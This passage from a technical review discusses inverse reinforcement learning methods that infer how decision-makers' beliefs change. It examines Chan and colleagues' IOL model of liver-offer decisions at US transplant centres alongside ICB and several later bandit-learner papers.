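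The model uses outcomes only as inputs to the memory. The score does not require the perceived effect to match them, or even to be measured in years of survival. Solving the formula above for the perceived effect gives β plus 1/α times the log-odds of acting. The perceived effect therefore restates how likely the agent is to act, and only the assumption of perceived optimality justifies interpreting it as a belief about outcomes. In the example, doubling the weights and halving α would raise the perceived effect from 0.5 to 1 but leave the probabilities exactly the same.

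### A simulated learner

As with ICB, only a simulation can show whether the inferred beliefs are right. Chan and colleagues simulated an agent that sees five features and starts with random weights for each action. After each outcome, it adjusts the weights for the action it took:

new weights = old weights − λ × (predicted outcome − actual outcome) × features,

where λ sets the speed of learning. If the outcome is better than the agent predicted, the weights on features with positive values go up. They generated 10,000 histories of 50 decisions each. IOL correctly identified which action the agent thought better 99% of the time, whereas an estimate of the true treatment effect managed only 52%.

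The 99% is impressive because the agent's choices were noisy. Chan and colleagues set α to 1, so an agent that perceives an effect of 1 still declines to act 27% of the time, and copying its actions would not have been enough. The 52% matters less. It shows that the agent's beliefs had little to do with the truth, and Chan and colleagues say they designed the example to make existing approaches fail. They did not test ICB on it. The simulated agent also satisfied all three assumptions, and the score measures only whether the sign of the perceived effect is right, not the weights behind it. IOL also had 10,000 histories from which to learn the updating rule, while a real hospital has only one history.

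### Accepting and refusing livers

The main study is about liver offers. When a liver becomes available for one of its patients, a transplant centre can accept or refuse it, and centres refuse a large share. The data come from the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit that manages the US waiting list. After removing incomplete records, Chan and colleagues had about 500,000 records from 31 centres. They call these records patients, but the records are most likely offers, because the national extract in the ICB study held far fewer patients.

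The agent is a whole centre, because the data do not identify individual doctors. Its policy could therefore change when surgeons are replaced, even if no one has learned anything.

Mutual observability looks doubtful here. One of the 34 variables is the time between the organ's removal from the donor and its transplantation, which nobody knows when the offer arrives. Others describe the patient's condition "at transplant", which is odd to record for an offer that the centre refused. The list also omits the organ's earlier refusals, although Chan and colleagues say clinicians consider them.

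To study change over time, the researchers trained the model on 114,314 records from a single centre and plotted its weights every two years. The MELD score was the main consideration when it came into use in 2002, and its weight then fell until the policy settled. They suggest that clinicians grew reluctant to rely on one number and sometimes refused livers for very sick patients in the hope of a better match. In support, they report that a 2012 study by Jennifer Lai and colleagues found that 84% of the patients who died waiting had MELD scores of at least 15 and had declined at least one offer. That shows that such refusals were common, but not that they had become more common since 2002.

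MELD's weight could also fall even if the centre cared as much about severity as before, because the variables include both the MELD score and the creatinine, INR and bilirubin values it is computed from. The model can move weight from the score to these components with little effect on its predictions.

The study's most distinctive result is that the centre reacted more to bad outcomes than to good ones. Chan and colleagues found that when a bad outcome followed a refusal, the boundary between accepting and refusing moved further before the next offer, making the centre less likely to refuse again. ICB cannot provide this kind of evidence. A new national rule would change a centre's choices regardless of what had just happened to its patients, so a shift that follows a bad outcome suggests learning. It could still reflect a change of goals, for instance if a death made the surgeons more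 afraid of blame.

But the timing is a problem, because the model updates the memory with each outcome before the next decision. If the 114,314 records are offers, they would average about twelve a day even over twenty-five years, so the next decision would usually come long before anyone knows how long the last patient will live. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the delay, but reply that the strongest signal is usually a death very soon after the decision. Even a death within a week, however, would come dozens of offers too late. The model may therefore be responding partly to something correlated with later deaths, such as how sick the centre's patients were at the time.

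### What better prediction shows

Chan and colleagues also tested how well IOL predicts decisions at a centre not used in training. They trained it on records from the same large centre, used a second centre with 21,067 records to choose the settings, and tested it on a third with 14,295. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen refused one, so guessing scores 0.5. Average precision measures how well a method keeps refused offers out of the top of its ranking.

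| Method | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, linear | 0.798 | 0.647 |
| Behavioural cloning, deep network | 0.803 | 0.655 |
| Cloning with regularised rewards | 0.797 | 0.662 |
| Counterfactual IRL | 0.553 | 0.510 |
| IOL | **0.824** | **0.677** |

Behavioural cloning learns to predict the action directly from the context and assumes that the policy does not change over time. IOL's advantage of about 0.02 over the deep network means that it correctly ranks about two more of every 100 pairs of one accepted and one refused offer. The gain is small but larger than the reported uncertainty (0.006 for IOL and 0.002 for the deep network). IOL achieves this even though it is limited to a linear rule at each step, so the record probably contains some useful information about how the policy changes.

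The two-point gain is much weaker evidence about beliefs, because IOL uses earlier decisions and outcomes and the cloning methods don't. IOL could gain two points just from the fact that the centre has refused nearly everything that month. A fairer rival would be a network that also uses the past but doesn't model perceived effects, and the comparison doesn't include one. It also lacks a version of IOL with the outcomes shuffled, which would show whether outcomes matter at all. In the ICB simulations, too, methods whose estimates of beliefs had clearly different errors predicted behaviour about equally well.

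Counterfactual IRL's score of 0.553 does not establish that doctors act on beliefs that differ from the truth. The estimated "true" effects could be wrong, since centres may accept livers for patients who differ in ways that were not recorded. Chan and colleagues attribute the score to the method's unrealistic causal assumptions. Doctors could also know the true effects on survival but care about other things too.

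Three further datasets cover antibiotics for 23,106 intensive-care patients in Amsterdam, steroids for about 5,800 people with cystic fibrosis in the UK, and oxygen therapy for 6,321 patients on hospital wards in California. IOL's AUC was 0.686 for antibiotics (with an uncertainty of 0.092), 0.942 for steroids and 0.965 for oxygen therapy. None of these datasets records an outcome, so Chan and colleagues used the patient's next state instead. The results therefore show that the model can predict treatment in other settings, but not whether doctors learn from success and failure.

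### How IOL differs from ICB

The two papers describe their relationship differently. Chan and colleagues write that, without its focus on treatment effects, IOL could be seen as a more general, nonparametric extension of ICB. Hüyük and colleagues put IOL in a separate category because it does not describe behaviour in terms of rewards. The main differences are these:

| | B-ICB | NB-ICB | IOL |
|---|---|---|---|
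| Uses recorded outcomes | No | No | Yes |
| Allows exploration | Yes | Yes | No |
| How beliefs change | Bayes' rule | Random walk | Learned from the record |
| Estimates a true reward | Yes | No | No |

Exploration matters if, for example, a centre accepts a few livers from older donors to find out how well they work. B-ICB can explain this as an agent being unsure how much the donor's age matters. IOL has to infer that the centre thought those livers were good and, if it later stops accepting them, that it changed its mind.

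In both approaches, changing weights determine the choices. In the committee example, NB-ICB would estimate the product g × b and leave open whether the committee's values (g) or its beliefs (b) had changed. IOL treats g as fixed, so any change in the weights counts as a change in b. Recorded outcomes could help justify this assumption if the weights changed only when there was something to learn from, but the liver study does not show that. Chan and colleagues say that IOL gives only one plausible explanation of behaviour, and warn that people could misuse such methods to attribute false intentions to someone.

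The two registry studies also seem to disagree about MELD. In the ICB study, INR and creatinine became more important during the 2000s, whereas in the IOL study MELD's weight was highest at the start and then fell. Both findings can be right because they concern different decisions. Hüyük and colleagues studied which patient received each liver, a choice in which MELD sets the order of priority. The IOL study looks at whether a centre accepts a liver after the allocation rules have produced an offer. If most patients who receive offers already have high scores, the score does little to distinguish the offers a centre accepts from those it refuses, and the quality of the organ may matter more.

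The ICB study used national data and included MELD's components but not the score itself, whereas the IOL study used data from one centre and included both the components and the score. Testing whether surgeons' views of MELD really changed would require running both methods on the same centres with the same features.

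## What later work shows about recovering goals and beliefs

Even if both methods ran on the same centres with the same features, a change in the weights would not show whether surgeons had learned something or changed their goals. Choice probabilities depend only on the agent's current weights, so an agent with fixed goals and growing knowledge can behave exactly like a well-informed agent whose goals are changing.

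### Two centres with the same record

Suppose two transplant centres use Boltzmann choice with σ = 1. As in the committee example, the weight on severity is g × b, where g is how much the centre values a year of life and b is how many extra years it thinks a patient gains per unit of severity. Centre A's g stays constant, but its b changes as it gradually learns how much benefit sicker patients get. Centre B has known the correct b from the start, but its g rises as it gradually comes to care more about life-years.

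| Period | Centre A (g × b) | Centre B (g × b) | Chance of choosing a patient one unit sicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 × 0.5 | 0.25 × 2 | 62% |
| Middle | 1 × 1 | 0.5 × 2 | 73% |
| Late | 1 × 2 | 1 × 2 | 88% |

The probabilities are the same in every period, so more records of this kind would not help tell the centres apart. It would help to observe choices where both centres know that one treatment gives a year more than another, because early Centre A picks that treatment 73% of the time and early Centre B only 56%. An investigator could also ask the surgeons how many years they expect a transplant to add.

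Without such evidence, only an assumption can decide between the two explanations. Bayesian ICB assumes a fixed true reward and an agent that learns about it by Bayes' rule, and IOL assumes that the agent always wants the best outcome. Both methods would therefore describe both centres as if they were Centre A. The random-walk version of ICB leaves the question open, although its weights are called beliefs.

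Bayes' rule does at least exclude some histories. After 100 rewards, the agent in the earlier one-feature example would move its estimate by only 1/102 of the difference between the next reward and the one it expected, so a large, sudden change late in the record would fit this model badly. But a poor fit wouldn't show that the agent's goals had changed, since surgeons can also learn a lot at once, for example from a published trial.

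Some newer methods instead let the reward itself vary. Zoe Ashwood, Aditi Jha and Jonathan Pillow introduced dynamic IRL in 2022 to study animals, and applied it to mice exploring a labyrinth. In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of a few fixed maps, each of which assigns a value to every location, and the weights drift over time. SWIRL, which Jingyang Ke and colleagues published in 2025, assumes that the animal switches between several hidden modes, each with its own reward, and that its recent history can affect its decisions.

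Dynamic IRL and the random-walk version of ICB both use slowly drifting weights, but dynamic IRL treats the drift as changing goals, while ICB treats it as changing beliefs. Treating it as changing goals may be reasonable for a mouse that gets thirstier over an hour. But if a mouse heads for water more often because it has learned the way, dynamic IRL will still infer that it wants water more.

### When choices reveal the reward

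An agent's choices may not reveal its goals, even if those goals never change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer from a learner that eventually does well, called a no-regret learner. Such a learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, where regret is the total reward it has missed by not always taking the best action.

An agent with two actions always takes the first. It has no regret if the rewards are 1 and 0, and none if both are ½, because the actions are then equally good. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases. The two reward functions are about 0.71 apart (the straight-line distance between (1, 0) and (½, ½)), so any guess is off by at least 0.35 on average across the two cases. Over 1,000 rounds, the total error is at least 354 in at least one case. More data does not help, because the agent's behaviour never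 shows how much worse the other action is, if at all. The two reward functions represent different preferences and do not just differ by a constant added to every reward, since a Boltzmann agent with σ = 1 would take the first action 73% of the time in one case and 50% in the other.

The observer can still pick good actions by copying the learner's previous one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner misses out on 1 in the first round, 0.5 in the second and nothing after that, for a total regret of 1.5. An observer who guesses in the first round and then copies misses out on at most 1 in the first round, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third, for a total of at most 2.5. In general, if the learner's regret after T rounds is at most f(T), the observer's is at most 1 + f(T). With several states, the observer copies the last action taken in each state, and its regret is at most the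 number of states plus f(T).

This guarantee doesn't require the observer to understand anything about the agent's preferences. The paper acknowledges that finding only the best action "might not be very useful in practice", because one may want a reward function that still produces good behaviour in a new environment.

The results are better for a Boltzmann learner whose estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and runs the Boltzmann formula backwards. Let p(a) be the share of past rounds in which the learner took action a, K the number of actions and α the inverse of the randomness σ, as in ICB. If the rewards sum to a known number c, the estimate is

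R(a) = (1/α) × [ln p(a) − average of ln p over all actions] + c/K.

For example, suppose two actions have true rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and α = 2. A learner that knows the rewards takes the better action about 77% of the time. If it does so in 77 of 100 rounds, the formula gives 0.80 and 0.20. Now suppose it knows nothing for the first 20 rounds and chooses at random. It then takes the better action in about 72 of 100 rounds, and the formula gives 0.74 and 0.26. After 1,000 rounds, the early mistakes matter much less, and the estimates are 0.79 and 0.21.

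If the learner's own errors shrink at a typical rate, the observer's average error falls roughly as 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. This works because the learner keeps making mistakes, from which the observer can infer how much better one action is than another. Even when the learner knows the rewards, it takes the worse action 23% of the time, so it is not a no-regret learner. The method needs the right α, and the bound gets worse when the learner rarely takes some action. The bound also applies only after the learner has tried every action at least once.

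The paper makes two conjectures about how well an observer could match the Boltzmann learner's eventual choice probabilities. If they hold, the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence, would grow only as √T, with a factor that depends on α and the numbers of states and actions but not on the probability of the rarest action. Proving them would also give a guarantee about finding the best action.

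The paper cites neither ICB nor IOL, and its results apply to them only in part. The one-action example does not carry over directly to liver allocation, because the options there vary. Suppose a committee always picks the patient it thinks best. If it picks a patient who is one unit sicker over one who has waited two units longer, but not over one who has waited three units longer, its weight on severity must be between two and three times its weight on waiting. Varied contexts can therefore reveal the ratio of the weights even when the agent makes no mistakes, but not their overall size.

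The positive result is relevant to ICB because both versions of it also assume Boltzmann choice. But the result concerns the true reward, while the liver studies are about changing beliefs. Averaging over the whole record works only because the early differences eventually stop mattering, and a health authority would want to see those differences. The result also requires beliefs to converge to the truth, whereas IOL allows an agent to stay wrong forever.

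### Recovering beliefs instead of true rewards

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, argue that an observer should try to recover what the learner believes. They study a bandit without contexts, a setting where Guo and colleagues had shown that the true value of an option is hard to estimate if the learner seldom tries it. If the learner is expected to try the option n times, the observer's average error cannot fall below 1/(16√n). A good learner tries a poor option only about ln T times in T rounds. Increasing T from a thousand to a million doubles ln T, so the lower limit on the error falls by only 29%.

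In contrast, the learner's beliefs affect every choice it makes. Petriconi and colleagues conclude that, without further information, beliefs are the only reward-related quantities that actions can reveal. Five years earlier, Hüyük and colleagues had made a similar case for recovering the belief trajectory, but the newer paper does not cite them.

The method covers a family of learners that choose option a with probability

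v((μ_a − c)/s_a).

Here μ_a is the learner's estimate of the option's value and s_a is its uncertainty about that estimate. The function v rises from 0 to 1, like the cumulative normal distribution, and c is now the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. These learners closely resemble the posterior-sampling learners that Bayesian ICB assumes, but their formula is easier to invert. The observer can compute s_a without seeing any rewards, because it depends only on the learner's starting uncertainty, the noise in the rewards and the number of times the learner has tried each option.

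Suppose there are two options, with starting and noise variances of 1. The learner has tried the first option 8 times and the second 3 times, so its uncertainties, measured as standard deviations, are 1/3 and 1/2. It now picks the first with probability 0.84 and the second with probability 0.16. These probabilities correspond to +1 and −1 standard deviations on the normal curve, so the learner must think the first option is better by 1 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/2, or about 0.83.

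This calculation becomes unreliable once the learner strongly favours one option. With the same uncertainties, a probability of 0.99 for the first option implies a gap of 1.94, while 0.999 implies 2.58. Near 0.5, the same difference in probability would change the inferred gap by only about 0.02. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner does not pick its most frequent choice and both options have a minimum probability. A higher minimum makes each estimate more reliable but leaves fewer rounds to analyse.

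Their main error measure adds up the errors in the usable rounds but divides by the total number of rounds, so it can fall just because the learner has stopped exploring. In their simulations with four options and 2,000 rounds, this measure fell over time for posterior sampling and two other learners, but the average error in the usable rounds levelled off. The method thus tolerated learners that did not exactly fit its formula, but its estimates did not keep getting more accurate.

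In that test the observer also knew the exact choice probabilities. A real observer sees one choice per round, which gives little information about its probability. Petriconi and colleagues address this by studying learners that update only after batches of 500 to 2,000 choices, so the observer can count how often each option appears in a batch. Such batches don't exist for surgeons, who never face the same patients and organ 500 times. ICB instead pools information from nearby decisions. Petriconi and colleagues suggest future work that uses continuity between rounds, and they report a first experiment with a sliding window, for which they have no guarantee.

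The approach also suggests a way to look for changes other than ordinary learning. If the options are independent, a Bayesian learner revises its opinion of an option only after trying it. If the inferred gap between its opinions of two options changes while it is trying neither, the learner must have received information from elsewhere or changed what it wants. Telling which happened would require other evidence.

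### Discarding the early record

*Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards* (Kong, Zhang and Shen, 2026) also studies contextual bandits, but aims to recover the best policy. To do so, the observer discards the learner's choices from an initial "burn-in" period and trains a model to imitate the rest.

Let η be the chance that the learner makes a mistake after the burn-in, L the number of remaining rounds, d the number of features and K the number of options. Ignoring a constant and a term for the confidence level, the reward lost per decision by following the observer's policy is at most

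1/(1 − 2η) × √(d ln K × ln L / L).

A longer burn-in lowers the mistake rate, η, but also reduces the number of rounds kept, L. For instance, discarding 3,981 of 10,000 rounds raises the second factor by about 25%. If the mistake rate falls from 40% to 10% as a result, the first factor drops from 5 to 1.25, so the longer burn-in is well worth it. Discarding nearly all the rounds would leave too little data.

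Kong and colleagues prove that the loss falls as 1/√N for a record of N rounds, again ignoring logarithms. This matches the usual rate for the learner, even though the observer sees no rewards. They assume that a linear rule describes the best policy, that the best option always beats the others by some minimum amount, and that the learner's mistake rate never rises.

The researchers tested the method on simulated learners with 50 features and 200 options. An observer who used the whole record estimated the weights less accurately than the learner did. Discarding the best number of early rounds made the observer about as accurate as the learner, but the researchers found that number by trying many and comparing the results, which a real observer could not do. A fixed rule of discarding the first N^0.9 rounds did poorly on short records but came close to the best result on long ones.

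Kong and colleagues conclude that the underlying utility function is "entirely recoverable", which goes further than their evidence. The theorem concerns the quality of the observer's decisions, and the experiments compare only the direction of the weights, not their size. The result also relies on the learner succeeding. If a hospital settles on a bad rule, its late behaviour will be consistent and easy to imitate, but it won't reveal the best policy.

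Applied to the liver registry, this method could at best describe what surgeons now prioritise. It relies on late choices, which are useful for finding a good policy, so it would discard the years around the introduction of MELD. Those years interest Hüyük and colleagues most, because early choices show how the agent's views developed. The assumption about mistakes would also be doubtful, since medical knowledge, the patients and the rules for exception points kept changing.

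IBCB, the method for learners that update in batches, also recovers a single true reward, and its main advantage is speed. Xu and colleagues turn each choice into an inequality in which the chosen option's score is at least as high as each alternative's. They replace the unseen rewards with their expected values and look for the smallest weights that satisfy the inequalities. This avoids the repeated sampling in Bayesian ICB. On simulated data, IBCB took about 5 to 9 seconds to train, compared with 86 to 91 seconds for Bayesian ICB.

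IBCB also performed fairly well on the record of an inexperienced learner. When Xu and colleagues used only the first half of the record, IBCB's score for reproducing a learner's choices from the inferred reward fell from 0.882 to 0.842, while Bayesian ICB's fell from 0.805 to 0.730. This test measures how well a method recovers the goal from early behaviour, but not whether it describes the learner's beliefs during learning.

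In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), Kavinayan Sivakumar and colleagues move from bandits to problems where an agent's actions affect the situations it meets later. They collect a few sequences of behaviour at different points in the agent's training, learn to imitate its policy at each point, and use the imitated policies to estimate its reward. Like Kong and colleagues, they assume the reward stays fixed while the agent learns.

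### The lab's turn to language models

Two direct successors to ICB came from outside van der Schaar's lab. Xu and colleagues worked at Renmin University of China, and two of them, Xiao Zhang and Weiran Shen, later wrote the burn-in paper with Yuqi Kong. Van der Schaar's group has meanwhile applied IRL to language models. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), Hao Sun and van der Schaar review ways to infer a reward from human data, such as examples of good answers or people's choices between two answers. Developers can then train a language model to produce answers that score well on that reward.

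The standard version of this approach fits one reward to all the judgements, regardless of when people made them, so it does not account for people changing. Suppose someone prefers a confident medical answer in January, learns more about the subject, and prefers a cautious answer to the same question in June. Pooling the two judgements would make this person appear indifferent between the answers. Similarly, pooling the committee's early and late choices gave weights that were wrong for both periods.
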